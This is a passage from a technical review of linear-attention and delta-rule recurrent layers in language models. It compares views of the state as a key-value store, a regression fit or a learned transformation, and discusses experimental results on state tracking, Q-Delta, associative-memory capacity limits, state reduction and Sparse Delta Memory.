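The first factor is the state of plain linear attention. The second corrects for overlaps among the keys, and linear attention in effect replaces it with the identity matrix. In the two-key example, multiplying the additive state by the second factor gives the exact fit. A layer could use recursive least squares to update this fit at each token, but that takes more computation than the delta rule's single gradient step.

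Giving older pairs less weight in the fit produces the additive models with decay, if one again leaves out the second factor. Gated DeltaNet is equivalent to gradient steps with a penalty on large matrix entries, after rescaling β and the values. Softmax attention is also a regression fit when keys and queries have length one. It makes a new local fit for each query, using the pairs whose keys are near that query, so it has to keep every pair.

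Test-time training similarly treats the state as the weights of a small model that keeps learning while the larger model processes its input. This inner model can be nonlinear. In the layers that Sun and colleagues introduced under this name in 2024, for example, it can be a small neural network with one hidden layer. Titans, a related design, adds momentum, so that each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. When the inner model is nonlinear, the state is no longer a sum of outer products that a query multiplies, so it is not literally a store of pairs, although the regression description still applies.

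Wang and colleagues illustrated the recipe on the task of predicting the next vector in artificial sequences of 256 vectors. The sequences changed quickly for the first quarter and slowly after that. Linear attention had the largest errors, as expected with overlapping keys. Recursive least squares without decay also did badly after the first quarter, because it gave the outdated early data full weight, while softmax attention adapted quickly. The layers had no trained parameters, and the keys and values came straight from the data. The experiment therefore confirms that the formulas perform regression when given a regression problem, but it can't show that the layers of trained language models are given such problems.

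Showing that an update solves some optimisation problem also proves little. Hatamizadeh and colleagues derive Gated DeltaNet-2 by minimising the squared distance from the decayed state S̄, minus a term that grows with the agreement between the read S k and a fixed vector r. The solution is S̄ + r kᵀ for any r. They set r to the difference between the gated value and the gated read, but the derivation would also work for the additive rule or for a random vector. *Muir* (2026) gives a more informative derivation, from a loss that compares what the state returns for b ⊙ k with the gated value w ⊙ v. The gradient step in that derivation still has to be rescaled by the inverse of the erase gate to produce the right update.

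### What the regression view predicts

A defender of the pair-store view can accept all of the delta rule's algebra as a better way of writing to a store. The two views differ on what a trained model's state should do, and the regression view makes several predictions about this that the pair-store view does not.

Later tokens should do harm in proportion to how badly the state predicted their values. When a delta-rule head writes token t, the read at an older key k_j changes by

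β_t (k_tᵀk_j) (v_t − S_{t−1} k_t)

In the pair-store view, how much an old pair changes depends on the number of stored pairs and the overlap between their keys. The formula shows that it also depends on the residual. A thousand later tokens with overlapping keys would leave an old pair unchanged if the state already predicted all their values. An experimenter could test this by varying how predictable the later values are while holding the keys and the number of tokens fixed.

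Some results from Yang and colleagues fit this prediction. The researchers hid a passkey in repetitive filler text and tested whether 1.3-billion-parameter models could retrieve it. At a length of about 8,000 tokens, DeltaNet succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Mamba-2, which has decay and additive writes. When the researchers hid a number in ordinary prose instead, DeltaNet's success rate was 18.6% at about 4,000 tokens, compared with 56.2% for Mamba-2 and 92.2% for Gated DeltaNet. Repetitive filler should soon produce small residuals and so leave the stored passkey mostly intact, while varied prose keeps producing large ones. The results make the prediction plausible but don't confirm it, because Mamba-2's decay could explain its own failure on the filler and the scores don't measure the residuals.

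If the state of a delta-rule head is a running regression fit, repeating a list of key-value pairs should improve recall of the early ones, because the second pass reduces interference between pairs. In an additive head without decay, a second pass only scales every read by the same factor, which the layer's normalisation then cancels. Testing this prediction requires a single layer or direct control of the keys, since a deeper model could detect the repetition and compute different keys the second time.

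The regression view also gives a different meaning to a read with a key that no token has written to. For a pair store, the result is a mixture of values that belong elsewhere. For a regression, it is a prediction, and it can be correct. Suppose that every value in a text is the same linear function of its key, v = A k. The difference between the state and A then obeys

S_t − A = (S_{t−1} − A)(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)

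Each token removes part of the difference between the state and A along the direction of its key, so after enough varied keys the state approaches A and returns the right value even for new keys. Recall tests such as MQAR cannot detect this ability because their random pairings leave no rule to learn. A test for it would need pairs that follow a rule and queries for keys that have not appeared.

How much the two views differ in practice depends on the residuals in trained models. If keys rarely overlap, the state returns almost nothing for a new key, so the residual is close to the full value and the matrix is nearly a plain list of key-value pairs. If keys overlap heavily and values are often predictable, the residuals look quite different from the values, and a search of the matrix for the original values will look for the wrong vectors. Recording v_t and S_{t−1} k_t while a model processes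 ordinary text is enough to tell which case applies to a given head.

A stronger version of the view holds that these layers work well because they reduce the regression loss, so a better fit should produce a better language model. Schlag and colleagues found that replacing additive writes with the delta rule improved perplexity, which is some evidence for this claim, but there is also evidence against it, discussed under the third view. The loss is unusual because the model produces both the inputs (the keys) and the targets (the values). Ordinary training shapes the keys, values and write strengths only so that the whole network predicts the next token, and it doesn't require v_t to be the vector that a later query should retrieve.

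## The view that the state is a learned transformation or summary

The names key, value and query describe the roles that designers intended for three vectors. Training optimises only for prediction, and a head can improve prediction without storing key-value pairs and looking them up. In the sceptical view, experiments on trained models are needed to find out what a head does with its state, because the update equations show only what it can do.

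Suppose a head has learned to give every token almost the same key k. Under the additive rule, its state is then the sum of all the values, times kᵀ. Every query returns this sum, scaled, and normalisation removes most of the difference in scale. With a decay gate, the read becomes a running average of recent values, which later layers could use to identify what the text is about. Recurrent states in hybrid models do carry information of this kind, including the language and persona of a conversation. The matrix is still a sum of outer products, but a query cannot single out any one value in it. The head passes on the mixture of values, which would count as interference under the pair-store view.

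Multiplying the later state of such a head by a token's recorded key would give a vector no closer to that token's value than to the values of neighbouring tokens. A sceptic has to make specific predictions like this one, because any result is compatible with the claim that training may have found some other use for the matrix.

### Test-time training with the gradient reversed

Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested the usual view of test-time-training layers, in which the state is the weights of a small inner model. On this view, the inner model memorises key-value pairs and the query retrieves from it. They experimented with the published designs LaCT, which updates its inner model on large chunks of tokens, and ViTTT, which processes images.

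Liu and colleagues took trained LaCT models and ran extra gradient steps on the inner model at inference. The inner loss fell, but performance got steadily worse, both in a language model and in a model that renders a scene from new viewpoints. If the layer works by memorising, the better fit should have helped, or at least done no harm.

They also trained models from scratch with the inner gradient reversed, so that every update made the fit worse. In another experiment, they used the key in place of the query when computing the layer's output. Neither change did much damage:

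| Version | Language model (perplexity, lower is better) | New viewpoints (signal-to-noise ratio in dB, higher is better) | Image classification (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Query replaced by key | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |
| Reduced to linear attention | 16.80 | 25.73 | 79.54% |

Finally, Liu and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of a trained viewpoint model in two dimensions and found that they had clearly different distributions in every layer. At reading time, the inner model therefore receives inputs that look unlike the ones it learned from, so they conclude that it can't be retrieving reliably.

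Their alternative account is in the last row of the table. Write the inner model as W φ(x), where W is its last layer and φ stands for everything before that. If the last layer is linear and has no bias term, one gradient step on a key k changes W to

W + g φ(k)ᵀ

where g is the step size times the direction in which the output should move to lower the loss. This is an outer-product write with φ(k) as the key and g as the value. A query q then reads the result with φ(q), computed after the update. The same form holds over many tokens and with momentum. So even when the inner model is nonlinear, its last layer accumulates outer products as linear attention does, starting from trained weights instead of zeros.

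Liu and colleagues then removed the extra components one at a time until only plain linear attention remained. Updating only the last layer gave the best results on all three tasks, with a perplexity of 15.93 for the language model. Removing all the extra components raised perplexity by 0.37 compared with the original and made the layer about 29 times faster.

### What these results refute

Linear attention, which Liu and colleagues present as an alternative to memorisation, is also the rule that Kohonen used for his associative memory. Showing that a layer reduces to linear attention therefore cannot count against the view that the layer stores pairs. Any evidence against that view has to come from the experiments, which vary in how strong a case they can support.

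The reversed-gradient experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Both LaCT and ViTTT use the loss −vᵀf(k), where f is the inner model. Reversing the gradient of this loss has exactly the same effect as replacing v with −v. The layer then stores every value with its sign flipped, and training can undo this by adjusting the matrix that produces the values, or a later one. Liu and colleagues also explain the result by saying that training absorbs the sign. If so, the experiment would almost certainly have given the same result whether or not the layer is a memory.

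Reversing the gradient steps would be a real test with the delta rule's squared error. For a key of length one, each reversed step multiplies the error at that key by 1 + β instead of 1 − β. With β = 0.5 and no decay, writing the same pair ten times would make the error about 58 times larger, and no fixed sign change elsewhere in the network could correct that. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes a newer layer that would suit this test because its inner model has several layers and it takes each gradient step on the squared error.

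The results with extra gradient steps can also be interpreted more mildly. The loss −vᵀf(k) has no minimum when f is linear, because a larger write always lowers it. Two steps on each pair would double both the wanted value and the interference, so a lower loss doesn't mean more accurate recall. The rest of the network was also tuned to the original number of steps, and Liu and colleagues attribute the damage to this mismatch. Training models with more steps from the start would distinguish the two explanations.

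Queries and keys can look quite different and still match. For example, if the keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the queries are (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), the queries would form a cluster far from the keys on a plot. But both keys are zero in the third coordinate, so the third column of the state stays zero, and each query returns exactly the value stored under its key. Retrieval depends on whether a query overlaps more with the right key than with the wrong ones, which a plot of the two distributions doesn't show.

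The result of replacing the query with the key is harder to explain away, because it shows that these layers do not need a separate address for reading. However, a memory can work without one, as the fast-weight network of Ba and colleagues did. The three tasks also do not isolate recall. Arora and colleagues found that only a small share of tokens depends on recall, so a layer could lose much of its ability to retrieve with little effect on average perplexity. Running the same substitution on MQAR would be more informative.

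These results count most against the strong version of the regression view, which holds that these layers work well because they fit their pairs well. Deeper inner models and momentum should improve the fit, yet Liu and colleagues could remove them with little loss in the language model's performance. The results are largely compatible with the pair-store view, and one supports it. When the whole inner model keeps changing, φ changes too, so a query computed now may no longer match a key computed earlier. Updating only the last layer keeps φ fixed, and that version performed best.

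### An update that moves content without storing any

Another argument for the sceptical view concerns how the update changes the old state. The delta rule multiplies the old state by I − β k kᵀ, called the transition matrix. This scales the old content along the key by 1 − β. If β is at most 1, the scaling can only shrink that content, but if β can reach 2, it can also reverse its sign.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, give a small example. Let the key be k = (1, −1)/√2, which has length one, and let β = 2. The transition matrix is then

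```
I − 2 k kᵀ  =   0  1
                1  0
```

If the value is zero, the head adds nothing, and the whole update consists of multiplying the state by this matrix. Applied to the state from the first example in this reference, which stores (3, 5) under (1, 0) and (2, 7) under (0, 1), it gives

```
state before    state after
 3  2            2  3
 5  7            7  5
```

The two columns have swapped places. The query (1, 0) used to return (3, 5) and now returns (2, 7), although no new content has entered the state. With β = 1, the same key would have replaced both columns with their average, (2.5, 6), making the two values impossible to tell apart.

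A model needs this operation for state-tracking tasks, such as following a program that swaps variables or a shell game in which someone shuffles cups. In the program, each column holds the content of one variable, and a line such as `a, b = b, a` exchanges two columns.

A simpler task is parity, deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. A head can solve it by reversing the sign of one column at every 1. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that transition matrices which only shrink content cannot solve parity for sequences of arbitrary length. On a long run of ones, the state either converges or grows steadily, and with limited numerical precision, odd and even counts eventually become indistinguishable. The negative eigenvalue in the title is the transition matrix's eigenvalue 1 −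 β, which is negative when β exceeds 1.

Models trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols were tested on sequences of up to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, DeltaNet's parity score rose from 0.017 to 1.000 when β could reach 2. In another task, the model had to track five objects through pairwise swaps. A single DeltaNet layer with the wider β range learned this task fully, while five layers with the ordinary range failed on sequences slightly longer than those in training.

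DeltaProduct, which applies several delta-rule steps per token, extends this to more complicated shuffles. Any rearrangement of n objects is a series of at most n − 1 swaps, so one layer with n − 1 steps per token is enough. Siems and colleagues trained single layers on sequences of 128 rearrangements and tested them on up to 512. Three objects required two steps and five required four, as the theory suggests, but four objects required only two steps instead of the expected three.

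The explanation is geometric. Two reflections in a row make a rotation, and the 24 ways to rearrange four objects correspond exactly to the 24 rotations of a cube, because each rotation rearranges the cube's four long diagonals in a different way. In the trained layer, Siems and colleagues found a head with both values of β close to 2 for all 24 rearrangements. Three dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variation in its keys. Four addresses cannot all be at right angles to each other in three dimensions, so the head had apparently learned to track the orientation of a cube instead of keeping a list of four positions, which makes it the clearest case of a state that works as a transformation.

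### How far the argument reaches

A defender of the pair-store view can reply that a head can only move content it has stored. In the swap example, both values survive intact and each acquires a new key. The delta-rule expansion that keeps the original values and lets the keys change describes this exactly, with the first value's key going from (1, 0) to (0, 1). On this reply, the head is a store that can also change the keys of its stored values. But multiplying the later state by a key recorded at the write would now return the wrong value, so a researcher would first have to apply every later transition to that key. For the cube, even that gives little insight, because the useful information is in the accumulated rotation.

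The regression view explains this case less well, because the head that tracks the cube relies on steps with β = 2, which don't reduce the recall loss. Siems and colleagues did derive DeltaProduct as several gradient steps on that loss, and the derivation helped them find a useful design.

Merrill and colleagues' experiments suggest that storing and rearranging are separate abilities of the same matrix. They trained a Gated DeltaNet without attention layers on short programs. The model tracked variables almost perfectly when β could reach 2, but when β was limited to 1, its accuracy fell to 21% after 64 updates, close to guessing among five values. The same limit only lowered accuracy from 83% to 80% on a task that required looking up one bit in a list of 64.

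*Learning* to use a reflection also seems to be confined to particular heads. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, trained a 280-million-parameter DeltaNet on records of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print some of them. In the layer they examined most closely, one head kept β near 2 for most tokens. Restricting β to at most 1 in that head damaged the model's tracking, while restricting any other head in the layer had no effect. Real code is harder to track because the text often doesn't show what happened, for instance when a program swaps two variables only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then has to track probabilities, and the paper shows that a linear state can decay exponentially as the model rules out possibilities.

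*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sharpens the contrast with storage by comparing assignments that replace a value, such as `x = 4`, with swaps between variables. The researchers trained 275-million-parameter Gated DeltaNets on up to 256 assignments. The models handled replaced values perfectly on much longer sequences, whatever the range of β. With swaps, models limited to β ≤ 1 began to fail just beyond the training length, while models allowed a larger β worked up to about ten times that length. The paper also qualifies the parity theorem. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can in principle let a model with β ≤ 1 distinguish odd from even.

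Ordinary pretraining, however, did not produce the same skill. Olmo Hybrid, which has seven billion parameters and allows β up to 2, scored at chance on swaps at every length, compared with about 90% on replaced values. Many current models could not perform an exact swap in a single write. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5 keep β in the ordinary range. In their own tests, the wider range made little difference to how language-modelling loss improved with scale. The swap argument therefore proves that a state can compute, but nobody has shown that this matters much for the states of most deployed language models.

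### Correcting what the query returns

Park, Kim and Park (2026), in *Q-Delta*, point out that the delta rule corrects S k, what the state returns for the key, but the layer outputs S q, what the state returns for the query, which the update doesn't take into account. In their 340-million-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between the two reads was about 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

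Their rule subtracts part of the query's read as well. With S̄ again standing for the state after decay, the update is

S_t = S̄ + β (v − S̄ k − λ S̄ q) kᵀ

where λ is a learned number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero gives Gated DeltaNet.

The gains were largest in long-context retrieval. Park and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and tested how well they retrieved items hidden in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens. Averaged over nine settings, Q-Delta retrieved 90.0% of the items and Gated DeltaNet 83.5%. For long random identifiers in the longest texts, Q-Delta scored 48.0% and Gated DeltaNet 21.4%. In tests of recall from real documents at 340 million parameters, Q-Delta did better than Gated DeltaNet on three tasks and worse on three.

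It is less clear that the rule does what its motivation suggests. It still writes the correction under the key, so if the key and query are orthogonal, the current read does not change. A defender of the pair-store view could add that the current query is the wrong thing to check. That query is meant to retrieve something stored earlier, whereas a future query for the new pair should resemble the new key, and the ordinary delta rule already corrects the read at that key. And since the improvement is mainly in retrieval, it is hardly evidence that the state is not a memory.

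The result is harder to reconcile with the regression view, because a model can evidently retrieve better while fitting its own keys and values less closely. In the two-key example, the ordinary delta rule with β = 1 makes the second key return its value, (0, 1), exactly. With λ = 0.5 and a query of (1, 0), Q-Delta makes it return (−0.5, 1), which is by design a worse fit to the newest pair. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not a strict gradient step even on the combined error it uses.

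In their measurements, a write removed only about 4% of the combined error on average over the training of the 340-million-parameter model. If other delta-rule models behave similarly, a typical write adds a small multiple of the new value and leaves nearly everything else in place, much as the additive rule does. It would neither fit its pair nor replace an old value.

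## How many associations fit before they interfere

A head with a 128 by 128 state can hold 128 associations if every read must return the stored value exactly. That number rises to about 350, or to more than a thousand, if a read only has to match the right value better than it matches any other candidate.

### Exact recovery

Kohonen and Ruohonen showed that linearly independent keys are sufficient for exact recovery. They are also necessary if the values can be arbitrary. If a third key equals 0.6 k_1 + 0.8 k_2, a state that returns v_1 and v_2 for the first two keys must return 0.6 v_1 + 0.8 v_2 for the third, even if the third key was paired with a different value. A d_k-dimensional space contains at most d_k linearly independent keys, so the 128 by 128 head can store at most 128 associations with arbitrary values and recover them all exactly.

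Under the additive rule, even independent keys interfere if they overlap. Zhong and colleagues' estimate of this noise for random keys takes only a few steps to derive. Take N keys of length one that point in random directions, and read with k_j, so that every other value v_i contributes in proportion to the overlap k_iᵀk_j. Rotate the coordinates so that k_j lies along the first axis, and the overlap becomes the first entry of k_i. The squares of that key's d_k entries add up to 1, and a random direction favours none of them, so the squared overlap is 1/d_k on average. Overlaps are positive as often as they are negative, which means that the contributions of different tokens neither reinforce nor cancel each other systematically, and their squared lengths add up. If all values have the same length, this gives

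squared noise / squared signal ≈ (N − 1) / d_k

With 14 random pairs in the 128 by 128 head, the noise is about a third as long as the value. With 129 pairs, the two are equally long.

Lufkin, Figliolia and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Associative Memories*, start from the same split into signal and noise. Citing earlier work on Hopfield networks, a classic kind of associative memory, they conclude that retrieval degrades rapidly once the text is longer than some multiple of d_k, and that this limit also applies to DeltaNet. This is right about the accuracy of the retrieved vector, but top-1 retrieval can succeed even when that vector is very noisy, whereas a Hopfield network has to reproduce every entry of a stored pattern.

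### Picking the right value from a list

Suppose the values are random vectors of length one too, and each candidate's score is its dot product with the read. The right value scores about 1. The noise is long, but it is spread over d_v directions, and a wrong candidate picks up only the part that lies along its own direction, on average 1/d_v of the squared length. The scores of wrong candidates therefore scatter around zero with a standard deviation of

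σ ≈ √(N / (d_k d_v))

With 350 pairs in the 128 by 128 head, the noise is about 1.65 times as long as the value, yet σ is only 0.15. The right candidate scores almost seven standard deviations above a typical wrong one.

There are many wrong candidates, however, and a single high score among them is enough to cause an error. The highest of p roughly Gaussian scores lies about √(2 log p) standard deviations above zero, where log is the natural logarithm. For a square state with d rows and columns and p stored pairs, that highest score reaches 1 when

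p log p / d² = 1/2

The limit for top-1 retrieval therefore grows with the number of entries in the matrix, up to a logarithmic factor, while the limit for exact recovery grows only with the number of columns.

This estimate ignores several complications, but it gives the exact limit for the best possible matrix. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved this for random Gaussian keys and values in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. As d grows, some matrix almost certainly retrieves all p values if p log p/d² stays below 1/2, and almost certainly no matrix does if it stays above 1/2. In *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) used methods from statistical physics to reach the same number for a simplified problem, in which every key has its own separate list of candidates. They later proved the limit for that problem.

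The additive rule produces a plain sum of outer products, for which the limit is p log p/d² = 1/8. Two factors of two explain the difference. First, the right value's score is as noisy as the others, so the gap between a right and a wrong score has variance 2σ² instead of σ². Second, each of the p keys has p − 1 wrong candidates, so about p² gaps must all stay positive. The worst of these gaps lies about √(2 log p²) = √(4 log p) standard deviations below average. Setting √2 σ √(4 log p) equal to 1 gives the limit of 1/8. Barnfield and colleagues proved that the plain sum works below this load, and Giorlandino and colleagues found in simulations that it fails at about this load.

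### How the best matrix does better

When a 128 by 128 matrix stores 1,000 random pairs as a plain sum, σ is about 0.25. For a typical key, the right score is about 1 and the highest wrong score is about 0.8, so retrieval works. But the right scores also vary between keys. The lowest of the thousand is about 0.2, while some others are 1.5 or more, far above the roughly 0.8 they typically have to exceed.

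A better matrix makes the right scores more even. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices to retrieve as many values as possible. The wrong scores still had a Gaussian distribution, as in the plain sum, but the right scores fell in a narrow band just above the usual highest wrong score. The total signal was no larger, but less of it went to keys that were already safe from error.

The proof by Barnfield and colleagues constructs such a matrix explicitly. It splits the coordinates into a large block and a small one, and stores every pair in the large block as a plain sum. A small share of the keys then have a right score that is too low or barely high enough. The construction stores only these keys' pairs again in the small block, each with a weight that depends on how much the score falls short. Because few pairs go into the small block, they hardly interfere with each other.

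A recurrent layer can't follow this recipe while processing a sequence, because the recipe requires knowing which keys fail after all the pairs are stored. The delta rule corrects a new pair for interference from earlier pairs, but it can't account for later ones. The recipe also works only for very large matrices. With d = 128 and 1,000 pairs, the formula for the "small" block would assign it 100 of the 128 coordinates. The limit of 1/2 is an upper bound for any update rule on random vectors, but a rule that processes pairs one at a time is not guaranteed to get near it.

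Barnfield and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, which may suit a read that later layers will refine. The right value must score above the average of the top 10% (or another fixed share) of wrong candidates, which guarantees it a place in the top 10%. The limit on associations then has no logarithm. For a 10% share, their formula gives about 0.246 d² associations, with a vanishing fraction of exceptions.

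| Requirement | Matrix | Associations in a 128 by 128 state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery of arbitrary values | best possible | 128 |
| Right value scores highest, for every key | plain sum | about 350 |
| Right value scores highest, for every key | best possible | about 1,160 |
| Right value beats the average of the top 10%, for nearly every key | best possible | about 4,000 |

All but the first of these figures come from formulas for infinitely large matrices, and finite matrices approach those formulas slowly as they grow. Giorlandino and colleagues found that matrices of realistic size store more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the best matrix needs d² = p (2 log p − 3 log log p), apart from smaller terms, and their simulations fit this well. For d = 128, the log log term would raise the limit from about 1,160 associations to about 1,800.

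The formulas also assume that keys and values point in random directions, that no two keys share a value, and that the stored values are the only candidates. Real text repeats keys and produces similar ones, which makes retrieval harder, but training could spread the keys out better than chance would.

### Experiments with learned keys

Schlag and colleagues tested the limit for exact recovery in 2021. Each sequence listed 20 to 600 key-value pairs with no repeated keys and ended with one of the keys as a query. With 64-entry keys, a linear-attention layer with additive writes began to make errors at about 60 pairs. When a feature map expanded each key to 128, 256 or 384 entries, errors appeared as the number of pairs approached the expanded key size. Softmax attention did better than all of these, although it had some trouble converging above 500 pairs.

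Schlag and colleagues measured the squared distance between the read and the right value, so their layers had to reproduce the value. Choosing it from a list would have been easier, so this result doesn't prove that a linear-attention head can hold only d_k pairs. At 60 pairs, random keys would have produced almost as much noise as signal, so the trained layer must have learned nearly orthogonal keys. This was possible because each test used a fixed set of keys no larger than the number of pairs.

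Lindqvist and Orvieto's MQAR experiments come closer to top-1 retrieval in a working layer. The smaller tests had 4,096 possible keys, far too many to be orthogonal, and counted an answer as correct if the model predicted the right token. The basic model had four heads with 16 by 16 states, or 1,024 state entries. As the number of pairs increased, the number it retrieved approached 32, and accuracy declined smoothly. Layers with 256 and 4,096 state entries also retrieved about S/32 associations, where S is the number of state entries.

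To find out whether the state or the rest of the network set this limit, they held S fixed and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million, the number of heads from 1 to 16, and the shape of the state from four times as wide as it was tall to four times as tall as it was wide. The limit stayed close to S/32 in most versions. The main exceptions were narrow models with the largest state and some models with lopsided states and few heads.

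The layout of the state should matter little because σ depends on d_k and d_v only through their product. If several heads store the same pairs under unrelated keys, the scores for the correct values add up across heads while the noise partly cancels, and σ becomes √(N/S), where S is the total number of entries across all heads. The theory also predicts that capacity is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidate values, so going from 4,096 to 16,384 candidates should reduce it from S/32 to about S/37. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured a capacity of S/36 with the larger vocabulary.

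They then used this ratio to predict that a layer the size of those in their language models would retrieve about 3,600 associations. Such a layer has eight heads with 128 by 128 states, or 131,072 entries in total. They trained single layers directly on the task, gradually raising the number of pairs to 4,096 in a text of about 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of the 4,096 pairs, and linear attention retrieved 3,018.

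For one 128 by 128 head, S/32 would be 512 associations, which is between the 350 of the plain sum and the 1,160 of the best matrix. However, these theoretical limits require every query to succeed, while the experiments count how many succeed. It is fairer to estimate how often a plain sum of random pairs would succeed in the large test. With 4,096 pairs and 131,072 entries, σ is about 0.18, so the right score is more than five standard deviations above zero. The highest of 16,000 wrong scores is usually about four standard deviations above zero. Allowing for noise in the right score, more than 90% of queries should succeed, compared with 84% for the trained DeltaNet layer and 74% for trained linear attention.

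Learned keys did not beat random keys in this case. One likely reason is the SiLU activation, which removes most negative entries from the keys and so makes them overlap more. That would also explain why the delta rule, which compensates for overlaps, did better than the additive rule here. The layers may also have needed more training. Either way, S/36 describes what these layers learned to do, and a matrix of this size can probably hold more.

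Lindqvist and Orvieto obtained a similar ratio, about S/30, when small single-layer models had to copy a list of random tokens. In the large version of this test, the list had 4,096 tokens and the state stopped changing before the copying began:

| Layer | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per head | 3,428 |
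| Gated linear attention, one factor per key channel | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 |

All six have the same number of state entries. The two designs with a decay factor for each key channel did worst because many of their channels never learned to keep α close enough to 1, so they kept erasing the list while it was still coming in. The ranking is different in language models, where Kimi Delta Attention had the best overall recall of the four linear designs that Lindqvist and Orvieto trained on ordinary text.

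### How much of the room language models use

These layers had a single task. In an ordinary language model, nothing requires the state to hold thousands of associations, and some evidence suggests that it holds much less than it could.

Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, examined the singular values of trained states, which measure how strongly a matrix responds to queries along each of its main directions. In a 370-million-parameter DeltaNet, a few directions dominated and many of the rest contributed little. They measure this with the effective rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For a 128 by 128 state, it ranges from 1, when only one direction has a nonzero singular value, to 128, when all directions are equally strong. They call the effective rank divided by 128 the rank utilisation, and treat a low value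 as a sign of wasted memory.

For that interpretation, a more realistic benchmark for rank utilisation is about 0.25, not 1. In Giorlandino and colleagues' theory, the singular values of the best matrix at full capacity follow a quarter-circle curve, so their average square is a quarter of the largest square. Such a matrix has an effective rank of only 32 out of 128, although it could not hold another association. The effective rank of a plain sum of many random pairs is no higher. Even a hard limit on the rank reduces capacity less than proportionally. The theoretical limit for p log p/d² falls from 0.50 to 0.46 if a matrix may use only half of its possible rank, and to 0.31 if it may use only a quarter.

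Another reason for caution about low rank is that the state can have no more independent directions than the keys written to it. A passage with few distinct things to remember will therefore leave a low-rank state, even in a model that would use more directions for another passage.

Removing part of the state is a more direct test. Nazari and Rusch deleted key channels and the matching query channels from trained models. Deleting each key channel removes one column of the state. They used several criteria to choose which of the existing channels to delete. They did not first rotate the keys to concentrate their content in fewer channels, because the short convolution gives each channel its own filter and a rotation would mix the channels. After the deletion, they trained the models a little more to recover performance.

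After half of the channels in a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters were removed, chosen by their effect on the training loss, perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 16.8 to 16.4, presumably because of the extra training. Perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 9.7 to 10.5, and average accuracy on a set of general tasks fell from 59.4% to 58.3%. Even removing half of the channels at random lowered accuracy only to 57.8%. Removing three quarters of them raised LAMBADA perplexity to 12.5 with the best method and 18.1 with random deletion.

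However, the same model lost much of its recall, so the deleted half of the state had been in use. In texts of about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy at finding hidden items dropped from 81.3% to 61.9%, this time with channels chosen to keep the remaining keys and queries as independent as possible. On RULER, a broader set of long-context tests, its score fell from 38.8 to 27.5. Average perplexity barely changed because so few tokens depend on recall.

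Nazari and Rusch halved the recurrent states of Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. It still retrieved every hidden item, and its RULER score fell only from 93.9 to 93.6. The model's softmax attention layers can retrieve the items without the recurrent states. These tests evidently don't require the states' full capacity, though whether a hybrid's states normally contribute to recall is a separate question.

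### A much larger store

If lack of room limits recall, a larger state should help. But in an ordinary linear-attention layer, every token reads and changes the whole matrix, so computation grows with the state. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the state a huge number of columns and having each token write to only 64 of them and read from only 64.

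To choose which columns to update, their layer splits each key into two halves of a few hundred numbers each and assigns a column to every pair of entries, one from each half. A column's score is the sum of its two entries, and the layer can find the 64 highest scores without computing all of them. It then applies the gated delta rule to those 64 columns and leaves the rest unchanged, with no decay. In the pair-store view, the keys are very long but almost entirely zero, and two keys that have no selected columns in common are exactly orthogonal.

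In the largest model, which has eight billion parameters, each head has 230,400 columns, compared with 64 in the Gated DeltaNet baseline. Its states contain about 8 billion numbers in total, compared with 2.2 million in the baseline, for the same amount of computation per token. Both models also have softmax attention layers, but these attend to only the last 128 tokens, so long-distance recall depends mainly on the recurrent states.

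Sparse Delta Memory averaged 50.3 on RULER over texts of about 4,000 to 131,000 tokens, compared with 34.3 for Gated DeltaNet. The same model with full softmax attention in place of the recurrent layers scored 61.3. The score for finding one long random identifier in ordinary prose improved most, from 32.6% with Gated DeltaNet to 74.9% with Sparse Delta Memory, slightly better than full attention.

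The comparison changes more than the size of the store. Sparse Delta Memory starts each text with a learned state, whereas Gated DeltaNet starts with zeros, and that learned state adds billions of trained numbers that the parameter count leaves out. Cabannes and colleagues therefore tested the ingredients separately in smaller models:

| Parameters | Layer | Numbers in all states | Initial state | RULER average |
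|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 0.6 million | zeros | 20.1 |
| 1.4 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 0.6 million | learned | 20.6 |
| 1.4 billion | Sparse Delta Memory | 553 million | zeros | 28.0 |
| 1.4 billion | Sparse Delta Memory | 553 million | learned | 31.4 |
| 0.8 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 0.3 million | zeros | 16.0 |
| 0.8 billion | Sparse Delta Memory | 42 million | learned | 20.2 |
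| 0.8 billion | Sparse Delta Memory | 170 million | learned | 20.7 |
| 0.8 billion | Sparse Delta Memory | 679 million | learned | 21.5 |

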